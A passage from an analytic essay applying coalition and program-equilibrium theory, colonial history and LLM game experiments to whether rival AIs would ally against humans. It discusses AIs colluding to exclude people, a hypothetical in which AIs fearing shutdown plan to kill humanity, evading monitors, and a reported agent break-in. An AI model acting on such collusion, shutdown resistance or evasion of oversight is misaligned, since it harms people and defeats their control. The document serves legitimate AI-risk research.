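Niou and Ordeshook (1986) use coalition theory to make this idea precise in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*. They assume that leaders want more resources but also care about their country's survival. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they ask whether self-interest alone can keep every state independent when nobody enforces agreements.

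Polborn and Polborn report that, in a 1990 model by Niou and Ordeshook, stability requires one player to control exactly half of all resources, as in the first example, where A has 50, B has 49 and C has 1. Attackers in this model can take part of what a victim owns. If A took C's 1, it would have 51 and could then defeat B, so B has a reason to defend C. B and C together can only match A, and A has no reason to help B take C's share. C therefore survives with only 1% of the resources. If A had 60, B could not protect C or itself.

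A weak party can survive and still lose its position. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish between *system stability*, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, and *resource stability*, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. Even resource stability would not protect humans for long if AI economies grew much faster than theirs, because humans might come to own a negligible share of the world without ever losing anything to an attack.

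Whether states balance against the strongest state depends on what a war would cost. Baliga and Sjöström contrast a 2006 model by Jordan, in which wealth is power and war costs nothing, with a 1999 model by Powell, in which the cost of war matters. Powell found no general tendency for states to balance.

### Colonial wars and partitions

The informal argument draws on colonial history, in which local allies sometimes decided the outcome of a war and rivals sometimes reached settlements that harmed a weaker people.

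In 1521, Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, including soldiers from the city-state of Tlaxcala. The Spaniards could not have taken the city alone. Spain later granted Tlaxcala its own government and some relief from tribute, although colonial officials eroded these privileges. The allies had less advanced weapons but supplied most of the soldiers, so they were not a weak party in the sense of premise 2.

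The Iroquois Confederacy in north-eastern North America gained from the rivalry between Britain and France, which competed for its support for decades with gifts and trade. After the British conquered French Canada in 1760, their commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back gifts to indigenous nations. Several of those nations attacked British forts in 1763, and the British restored some of the gifts. The confederacy's help had been worth most while Britain and France were still competing. Human help to an AI may similarly lose its value once the other AI is beaten.

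Siam, now Thailand, survived between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896, Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Siam lost territory on its borders, but each empire preferred an independent Siam to one under its rival's control. Siam resembled the player with a strength of 1 facing rivals with 5 and 5.5, except that an agreement between the rivals helped protect it.

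By contrast, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, partly to avoid fighting each other over it. The three powers balanced each other without Poland's help, just as the AIs with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 did in the earlier example. In Africa, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory at a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, and no African ruler took part. By 1914 European powers controlled nearly the whole continent and had not fought a major war with each other over how to divide it.

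These cases show that both results are possible, but not how likely either would be with AIs. Colonised peoples often had a large share of the soldiers, or land and labour that the colonisers wanted. Humans facing much stronger AIs might have none of these advantages.

### What humans could offer besides force

Giving humans a strength of 1 assumes that their help is a small amount of what the AIs already have. If so, an alliance may have little to offer. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) describes an earlier result by Esteban and Sákovics in which three players never form an alliance if the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. Efforts are complementary when each ally makes the other's contribution more useful. Konishi and Pan find that meaningful alliances can form if efforts are moderately complementary, but not if they are too complementary.

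A small amount of help can be worth much more when it complements an ally's efforts than when it only adds the same amount of force. Suppose B, with strength 49, and C, with strength 1, fight A, with strength 50. If B's and C's efforts are substitutes, their combined strength is 50. One formula for complementary efforts adds the square roots of the two strengths and squares the total, which gives (7 + 1)² = 64. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, B has a 49.5% chance alone, 50% if C's help is a substitute, and 56% if it is a complement.

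Humans currently run the power stations, data centres and chip factories that AIs depend on. Suppose A has 60 units of strength and B has 39, and a coalition needs both a majority of the strength and electricity that only humans can supply to win. A and humanity then have a Shapley value of one half each, and B is a null player. If humans did not control the electricity, they would be a null player too.

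This advantage shrinks if humans are divided. If two human groups can each supply all the electricity A needs, A's value rises to 2/3 and each group's falls to 1/6. With ten such groups, A's value is 10/11 and the humans together have 1/11. In a real negotiation they might get less, because A could keep asking for better terms.

Humans might also weaken one side. If 25 of A's 60 came from data centres that human governments could switch off, A would have 35 left and B would win with 39. This would work only if A could not move its software to other computers, defend the data centres or persuade the people in charge to leave them running.

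How much such an advantage matters depends on what humans control and how long the war lasts. Backup generators at a data centre often have enough fuel for a day or a few days, so cutting off electricity could matter in a war that lasts weeks. Existing chips can work for years, so stopping production of new ones would hardly affect a one-month war, but it could decide a ten-year one unless the AIs built their own factories in the meantime.

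An AI that can plan ahead might avoid a war until it no longer needs human help. In the example with 60 and 39, humans lose their influence as soon as A has its own power supply, even if B still depends on them completely, because A can then win alone. Humans would have to use their influence before then.

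## Whether AIs could make binding agreements that exclude humans

Premise 3 of the argument is that AIs can make binding agreements with each other that humans cannot join. In the junta example with strengths of 1, 5 and 5.5, humanity survives only because the two AIs can't make such an agreement.

No court could enforce a treaty between AIs stronger than any government. But AIs are software, and one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. Most arguments for premise 3 start from this fact.

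### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then outputs an action. In the arming game from the first section, two AIs get 3 each if both disarm and 1 each if both arm. An AI that arms alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Suppose both submit this program:

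*If the other program is identical to this one, disarm. Otherwise, arm.*

The programs match, so both AIs disarm and get 3. If A submitted anything else, B's program would arm, and A would get at most 1. Neither AI gains by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. The deal is binding without an outside enforcer because each program contains the punishment for breaking it.

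A pair of programs that always arm is also an equilibrium. So are many unequal deals, because Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the arming game, that minimum is 1. B might always disarm while A arms with probability one half, which gives A 3.5 on average and B 1.5, still more than B's minimum. Many agreements are possible when AIs can read each other's code, but that ability doesn't determine which one they will reach.

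The theorem holds for any number of players, including weak ones. Suppose two AIs and humanity run programs that divide 100 factories into 45, 45 and 10, and that punish anyone who changes its program. No player gains by deviating alone, but the theorem does not cover two players who deviate together. If both AIs switched to a program that gave them 50 each, only humans would be left to punish them. If humans could destroy six factories, each AI would still have 47, so both would gain by switching. If humans could destroy more than ten, each AI would have fewer than 45 and would lose by switching. A weak party's share therefore depends on the damage it can do, even when everyone can read everyone's code.

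### From exact copies to proofs

Exact matching is too brittle for practical use, because two AIs built by different companies would never match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a single comment to a program, which doesn't change how it behaves, is enough to make its former partner defect.

Later programs look at what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, this looks circular, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem removes the difficulty:

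1. If there were a proof that both programs disarm, both would find it and disarm.
2. So the programs' proof system can show that "both disarm" is true if it is provable.
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever a proof system can show this about a claim, it can also prove the claim itself.
4. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both disarm.

The programs must be able to search through long enough proofs. Nobody can exploit the programs as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

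A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect is more trusting but less safe. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines this program against one that defects unless it can prove cooperation. The trusting program cooperates and the other defects, however long they search for a proof. An AI that cooperated because it found no proof of betrayal could therefore be betrayed, even by a rival whose code it had read in full.

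*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes another approach, in which a program simulates its opponent's program and copies what it does, much as a tit for tat player copies the opponent's last move. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without running the simulation. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. An AI that always armed against this program would get a payoff of 4 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.15, compared with 3 if it cooperated.

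### How much the AIs must see

All these programs see the opponent's complete code. Real AIs might know only which company built a rival, or how it had behaved in tests. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their behaviour without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both AIs would arm in the arming game. Duclaux and colleagues also had eight programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation generally increased as the programs got more information about each other.

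How reliably an AI must be able to detect cheating depends on how much its rival could gain by it. Suppose A secretly replaces its program with one that arms, and B notices with probability *d*. A gets 1 if B notices and arms too, and 4 if B doesn't notice. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, and keeping the deal is worth 3, so A keeps the deal if *d* is above one third. But if arming in secret would win the war and be worth 100, A would keep the deal only if *d* were above about 98%. An agreement to disarm therefore needs much better verification than an agreement about something minor.

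Present-day AIs are neural networks with billions of numerical weights, and a rival that has the weights does not necessarily know what the network will do. Tests help only if the AI can't tell them apart from the real situation. Even a program that the rival understands perfectly doesn't guarantee how the AI will act if the AI can show the rival that program and connect a different one to its weapons.

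### The case for agreements among AIs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, thinks AIs might not need treaties. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the merged company must then keep its managers and employees from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could avoid much of that problem by building a third AI that pursued a combination of their goals.

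If A wants paperclips, B wants pencils, and the new AI values a paperclip and a pencil equally, it will make only whichever takes fewer resources. The AIs could instead give it a goal that reserves a fixed share of resources for each product. To hand over power safely, they could build the new AI in a place both can watch and transfer their resources in small steps, so that neither could gain much by stopping halfway.

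In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that AIs able to merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on such laws to protect them too. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. Human control would then make an AI a worse partner for other AIs, and perhaps a weaker competitor.

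Yudkowsky defended his example of twenty superintelligences in a forum discussion with the engineer Eric Drexler. He argued that if all twenty do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, humans should not expect to design a situation in which such intelligent systems fail to find a way to cooperate. Each AI could simulate a range of minds that the others might have and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. Their goals would not need to be similar, as long as they were not exact opposites.

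Another participant supported this with an example in which two AIs fear that humans will switch them both off. The AIs could kill all humans and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the universe. If each AI values winning at 1, and losing the toss or being switched off at 0, the plan is worth 0.5 to each. The plan loses its appeal only if each AI hates the other's victory as much as it wants its own, which makes losing worth −1 and the toss worth 0 on average. But the AIs would still need a way to make the loser accept the result, so the example shows why they would want a binding agreement, not that they could make one.

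According to Yudkowsky, humans are left out because they can't predict a superintelligence's actions well enough to make their own cooperation depend on those actions. If they could, they would not need to play AIs off against each other, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate. He also conceded that a formal proof was unlikely, that some possible sets of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor, and that weaker AIs might well fail to cooperate.

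Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* bases its main argument on how often the AIs can negotiate, but also gives two more technical arguments. One is that reasoners become more alike as they get better at reasoning. Each AI can then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and if it decides to conspire against humans, it can expect the others to decide the same. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms. A third criminal, whom they barely know, tells a different story and gets caught, although neither of the others meant to harm him.

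This argument is too strong because AIs that reason in the same way can still choose differently if they have different goals or information. Two copies of a chess program use identical methods, yet each tries to beat the other. Similar reasoning helps each AI predict what its rival will do, but it might predict an attack.

The other argument is close to Dai's. AIs that understand their own goals precisely could build a joint successor and check that it served all of them. Humans could not check it, because in this scenario they have not learned how to specify or verify an AI's goals. Any of the AIs could teach them, but none would want another party claiming resources. If humans offered an AI a small reward for exposing the plan, another AI could offer it a much larger one, such as a star system, to keep quiet.

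The essay says humans would be excluded both because they can't verify the agreement and because the AIs don't want them in it. If the AIs needed something from humans, they would have a reason to help humans verify the agreement.

### The case against a single AI bloc

Drexler considers it a mistake to assume that advanced AIs will act together. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) discusses systems that answer questions, propose plans or check each other's work for human users. He argues that collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different training and opposing tasks, when they can exchange little information, and when each decision stands alone. Developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. For example, a critic that shares all the habits of the system it checks will miss the same errors.

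Collusion is also harder if one defector can ruin it. Suppose each of twenty AIs has an independent 90% chance of joining a conspiracy. If a single refusal exposes it, the conspiracy has only a 12% chance of success. But if fifteen members are enough and the others can't stop them, it has a 99% chance. Having many AIs therefore protects humans only if humans can understand a warning and act on it in time.

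Most of Drexler's conditions would not hold in a war between AI coalitions. He describes AIs that humans run and whose communication humans can limit. AIs at war would choose their own partners, communicate freely and remember earlier dealings, though their differences might still keep them from cooperating. His argument supports the claim that humans could prevent such a war more strongly than the claim that the AIs fighting it would fail to cooperate.

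Yudkowsky objected to the proposal for a different reason. AIs that look for deception in other AIs have to think about minds and deception, and he would rather build a system that thinks about neither.

A forum commenter called jacob_cannell argued that two AIs that want to rebuild the universe in different ways are rivals, and that an alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other. He thought each AI would see humans as just one more party with different goals, so it would be as likely to join humans against the other AI as to join that AI against humans.

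The possible alliances are not equally likely, because an AI will choose the partner that adds most to its chance of winning, unless that partner would be too dangerous afterwards. When Yudkowsky replied that AIs could predict each other far better than humans could, jacob_cannell conceded that humans in such a world would probably have too little power to be useful partners. The two largely agree on that point but disagree about whether AIs would be that far ahead, which concerns premise 2 more than premise 3.

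He also argued that better verification could help humans. With a zero-knowledge proof, an AI can prove a fact about its code without revealing the rest. AIs that care somewhat about people could use such proofs to find each other, and their faults might then partly cancel out. If one AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase it, they might agree to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged. This requires that some AIs care about people and are strong enough together to protect them.

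If AIs' ability to cooperate grows gradually, as Barnett expects, they could still eventually act as a single agent, but the first AIs able to fight a war might not yet be able to merge.

### Agreements that fail

Even AIs that can make perfectly binding commitments might not reach an agreement. In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which describes how this could happen. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a program that determines its demand and its response if the demands clash. If Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, they can't both get what they want, and they may fight.

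Before they settle on their programs, each AI can do three kinds of things:

- commit itself to some limit, such as never accepting less than half;
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make commitments.

Alice might close a channel because Bob has less reason to commit to a high demand if she can't see it. Bob might do the same, and each could then commit without knowing what the other had done.

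In this model, neither AI hides its strength and all commitments are fully credible. This removes two main causes of war in Fearon's model, but the AIs can still fight. They may have wrong beliefs about each other when they commit, so DiGiovanni does not assume a Nash equilibrium. Suppose fighting is worth nothing and Bob can be sure of half the resource by asking for half. He expects to do better by demanding 70% if he thinks Alice is more than 71% likely to accept the remaining 30%. If Alice reasons the same way about Bob, their demands add up to 140% of the resource.

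AIs might commit to less dangerous policies. One reader of the model suggested that an AI could punish an excessive demand in proportion to the excess. If both AIs insist on 51%, such a rule leaves each with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the resource instead of all of it. Programs can also include a fallback for clashing demands, but the AIs must then agree on the fallback.

DiGiovanni's model shows that two AIs able to make binding agreements may still fail to reach one. The model includes no humans. It is a framework for further work and does not estimate how often bargaining would fail.

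### Whether humans can join

The mathematics of program equilibrium does not require the players to be AIs. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs if others can inspect them, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, apply their model to transparent institutions. Legal contracts already work similarly. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, each party commits to honouring the contract on condition that the other does.

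To join an agreement with an AI, humans would need to check what the AI had committed to. Yudkowsky argues that they would be excluded because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in which Duclaux and colleagues formalise their results, and a small, trusted program checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the models. A superintelligence could write a proof that its program would leave humans their share, and humans could check that proof by machine.

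Some forum commenters object that an AI clever enough to prove its honesty could also fake the proof. A correct proof checker makes faking very hard, but the AI could prove something other than what people need. The proof might describe a program that never runs, or define "leave humans their share" so loosely that the AI could meet the definition while taking everything. Nobody can yet produce a proof of honesty for a large neural network, and such a proof would also have to cover any successors the AI built.

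Humans have more trouble making their promises credible, because no AI can predict a government's future decisions from its constitution. If a government has a 99% chance of keeping a promise in any given year, it has a 90% chance of keeping it for ten years but only a 37% chance for a century. The government could put money or equipment under the control of software that both sides can inspect, but either side might still seize the equipment by force.

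In a war between two AIs, humans would supply electricity or soldiers during the fighting and receive their share of the prize afterwards. The AI they helped would therefore have to trust them only until the war ended, but they would have to trust it for ever. In the bargaining models, human allies face the problem that the winner no longer has any reason to give them their share. An AI whose code people could check might solve this problem. It would agree to be bound only if human help was worth more to it than the share it promised, and if it could not get the same help with an empty promise.

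### An AI that represents humans

Humans could also send an AI to negotiate for them. The programs in Tennenholtz's paper act for human users. An AI representative could read the other AIs' code, negotiate as fast as they do and sign agreements that humans don't fully understand. If humans had such a representative, premise 3 would be false even if no person could read a superintelligence's code.

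The outcome would then depend on whether the representative was aligned with the people it represented. Suppose that humans' power stations would get them 10 of the 100 factories in a settlement. A loyal representative would secure those 10 for humans, but a disloyal one could let the other AIs keep 8 in exchange for 2 of its own. The other AIs might be able to tell from its code that it would make this deal, while humans could not.

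Humans would still affect the outcome whether or not their representative was loyal, because their power stations would help one side win. The representative's loyalty would affect only their place in the settlement. Humans could limit the damage from a disloyal representative by keeping control of the power stations and supplying electricity only after an independent checker had approved the terms, but then they would need to understand the terms after all.

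Dai's point about human control creates a further difficulty, because other AIs can't rely on what the humans' representative signs if humans can retrain it at any time. But without the ability to retrain it, humans couldn't correct a disloyal representative. Humans might give up control over one treaty and keep it over everything else, provided that later retraining could not undo the treaty.

Yudkowsky would reply that people able to build a loyal superintelligence have already solved the main problem. That is true if the loyal superintelligence is the strongest AI. A loyal AI much weaker than its rivals can bring humans into negotiations, but it can't give the other AIs a reason to make a deal with them.

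### Pacts between enemies

AIs that could make any agreement binding would have little reason to fight each other, so premise 3 is in tension with premise 1. A war could still start if they committed to incompatible demands or misjudged each other's strength.

The premises fit together better if AIs can enforce some agreements but not others. Suppose two AIs at war would each detect cheating by the other 60% of the time. They could not agree to disarm, because secretly arming could win the war, so by the earlier calculation the detection rate would have to be above 98%. But they might agree not to make deals with humans. If a secret deal raised an AI's payoff only from 3 to 4, a detection rate above one third would be enough. The AIs would go on fighting each other while both kept humans out.

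A pact between AIs to exclude humans holds only if human help is worth little. If humans could decide the war, a secret deal with them would be worth as much as secretly arming, so this pact would also need a detection rate above 98%. At 60%, each AI would have a reason to break the pact and seek human help.

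## What AI agents do in experimental conflicts

The game-theoretic models so far predict what AIs would do from assumptions about their payoffs. Researchers can also have present-day AIs play similar games and record their choices. The AIs in these experiments are language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A program describes the game to the language model in words, and the language model replies with its move.

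### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions, with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks, or after ten periods if no one does. The players know about the ten-period limit in only one version. The instructions rank the outcomes in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma but give no numerical payoffs.

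| Version | Games ending in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% | 52% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% | 78% |
| Two players, told there are ten periods | 100% | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages, length unknown | 43% | 21% |

In every version, most wars began in the first period. A third player makes war more likely because one more agent might attack, but a larger share of the agents also attacked, about 62% in the version with three players compared with 49% in the basic version.

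The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 33%. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but 30% of its games with a third player ended in war, as did all of its games with a known length.

When the length of the game is unknown, attacking at once is an equilibrium, but so is peace if the players care enough about later periods. When the length is known, the usual argument starts from the last period, when both players will attack. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start. Gemini wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period, as expected from this argument.

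But the argument depends on payoffs that the instructions don't specify. Suppose payoffs add up over the periods, peace gives each player 3 per period, and mutual attack gives each 1. A player that waits in period nine and fights in period ten gets 3 + 1 = 4. If attacking alone gives 5, the player should attack in period nine, and for the same reason in every earlier period. If attacking alone gives only 3.5, the player does better to wait as long as the other does too, so peace until the last period is also an equilibrium. The models may therefore have repeated a textbook argument without checking that it applied.

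Messages reduced war even though they were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

The experiment can't show who would ally with whom, because attacks have no particular target and so a player can't join one opponent against the other.

### The same game in different words

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation. Each story has the structure of one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. In the main results, the same model plays both sides, and each side chooses once without communicating.

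The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time, although defecting is the dominant strategy. In the stories based on chicken, the models reached the best outcome 77% of the time. Results again varied widely by model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate of mutual cooperation was 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

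When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Keeping the stories but adding numerical payoffs lowered the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. Whether a model plays the equilibrium can therefore depend as much on how the game is described as on the game itself. An AI in a real conflict would face a detailed situation, as in the stories, but it might consider only its own gains, as the models mostly did when they saw only payoffs.

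Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of helping six of the models cooperate. A trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but contracts that bound the players to certain moves raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight.

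Messages therefore reduced conflict in Chupilkin's game but increased it in *GT-HARMBENCH*. In both, a player gains in the short run by exploiting an opponent that has promised to hold back. In Chupilkin's game, the prospect of further peaceful periods gave the models a reason not to exploit their opponents, but in each *GT-HARMBENCH* story they choose only once.

### Bargaining among three players

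A game needs at least three players for one to be left out of a deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain by trading blue for green. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or reject them.

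The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games, and then repeated those games with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and the better language model 62%. Programs written specifically for the game achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions. People and the language model bargained differently despite their similar totals. People proposed trades that looked fair but were often rejected, while GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave its partners a good deal and were usually accepted.

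Qian and colleagues did not calculate an equilibrium because the game was too complex, so the results can't show whether anyone played one. They also don't show how models treat people, because people played only with people and models only with copies of themselves. Even a mixed group would have revealed little about how players choose allies, because when both of the other players accept a trade, the game picks one of them at random and the proposer can't favour either.

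Other experiments are closer to coalition theory but include no humans. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 episodes in which language models form groups. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three copies of a model represent three constituencies and vote on a plan under either majority or unanimity rule. Under majority rule, two copies can agree on a plan at the expense of the third.

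### Whether models favour other models

AIs could exclude humans because they gain more from a deal with another AI, even if they have no preference for AI partners. A preference for other AIs would make exclusion more likely than the coalition models imply, and a preference for humans would make it less likely. The evidence on such preferences is mixed.

The most direct test showed no bias against people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini to two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between other agents. In one set of choices, where an even split gave each recipient 12 points, agents gave an average of about 15 to a recipient from their own group and 9 to one from the other group. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average choice returned to an even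 split.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to treat people fairly and does so once it knows it is dealing with them. But the agents were playing school pupils, so they may not have seen the division as one between AIs and humans. They also had nothing to gain from either recipient.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a slight preference for other AIs in a different setting. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled "AI assistant" and 11.8% when they were labelled "human participant". The difference between the "human participant" and unlabelled results was not significant, so the models trusted AIs a little more but did not discount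 people. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that whether models favor human experts or algorithms depends on how the question is put. In 2024, eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when the models saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm. For predictions about students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time, although the human was the better predictor in half of the trials.

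When Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the average difference in stated trust was close to zero. The newer models also bet on the better predictor more often, though they still preferred algorithms weakly. A bias in today's models may therefore disappear or reverse in the next generation.

Favouritism may also depend on what a model has seen others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed 18 models in small societies with arbitrary groups. Favouritism almost vanished when the agents had seen the groups treat each other equally, and it reversed when they had seen their own group favour the other one. When an individual's record conflicted with their group's, stronger models relied on the individual's. If AIs treat humans the same way, people with a record of keeping promises might find AI allies even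 where most AIs favour each other.

People discriminate against AIs. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play in groups of three, in which any two players could agree to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less than those labelled "Human". They were in 84% of final agreements, compared with 88%, but most of the difference in earnings came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

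Describing the AI as acting on behalf of a person made little difference. People who sent an AI to negotiate for them might therefore get worse terms from other people. The experiment doesn't show what terms they would get from AIs.

### From these models to far stronger ones

No player in these experiments is far stronger than another, so they do not test the situation in premise 1. Players also cannot read each other's code, as they can in program equilibrium, or eliminate a rival and keep its resources. The payoffs are words or numbers in a prompt, and the models are commercial products trained to be helpful. An AI with its own goals and something to lose might behave quite differently.

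Extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones is also hard. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it reached the best outcome. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the collective result worse when resources are scarce.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is equally limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The incident is evidence about whether AIs can act together, but not about whether rivals with different goals would ally.

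### A test with human and AI allies

No published experiment seems to have let a model choose between a human ally and an AI ally. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) lets models choose partners, but by personality. Godazgar and colleagues' game could be adapted to test this by giving two of the three seats to models from different developers and the third to a person. Each player would try to maximize its own points, and an alliance would need a minimum strength to win the 12 points.

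The experiment could then vary four things:

- *Strength.* If each model has a strength of 45 and an alliance needs 60, a person with a strength of 20 can complete a winning pair with either model. A person with a strength of 10 can't, and is a null player.
- *Labels.* Some players labelled "human" would really be models, and some labelled "AI" would be people. This would separate a reaction to the label from a reaction to how the player bargains.
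- *Enforcement.* The program could enforce every agreed division, enforce only those between models, or let the stronger ally take everything after the win.
- *Communication.* The models could exchange twenty messages for every one they exchange with the person. This would test the argument in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that the weak lose out because the strong negotiate with each other more often.

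If the person has a strength of 20 and the program enforces every deal, each model can win equally well with either partner. A model that chose the other model much more than half the time, on equal terms, would be favouring it. If it did so only when the program enforced deals between models but not deals with the person, premise 3 would explain the choice. If no deals were enforced and it preferred the person because a weaker ally would be easier to rob afterwards, people would help decide who won but still get nothing.

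The experiment would need about 200 independent groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that chooses the other model 60% of the time instead of 50%. It would also need models from several developers. A thousand games with one model could measure its habits precisely, but those habits might come from its developer's training methods.

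## Trade and property as reasons to spare humans

An AI that wins a war with human help might still have reasons not to rob its allies afterwards. According to premise 4 of the argument, it would have none, because the winners gain nothing by keeping humans as partners or respecting their property. Salib and Goldstein dispute this, arguing that trade could make people worth keeping as partners even for AIs that do everything better. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, also disputes the premise, arguing that AIs would respect human property even if people did no useful work.

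### Repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harms done to them (torts). In their "state of nature" matrix, where AIs have no rights, both sides attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on everyday contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

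Without a contract, even a small sale is a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, the buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. When a court can make the cheat pay, cheating brings only 2, so both do better by keeping their word. They can then trade repeatedly, gaining 3 each time, and after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

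| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

This is a stag hunt, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. How much the AI must trust humans depends on how far the value of trade exceeds 5000. If trade is worth 5001, the AI should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below 0.1%. If trade is worth 6000, the limit is 50%, and at 10,000 it is 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans can still dominate AIs. Humans would be giving up something valuable by giving up that control, so it would be a credible sign that they meant to trade.

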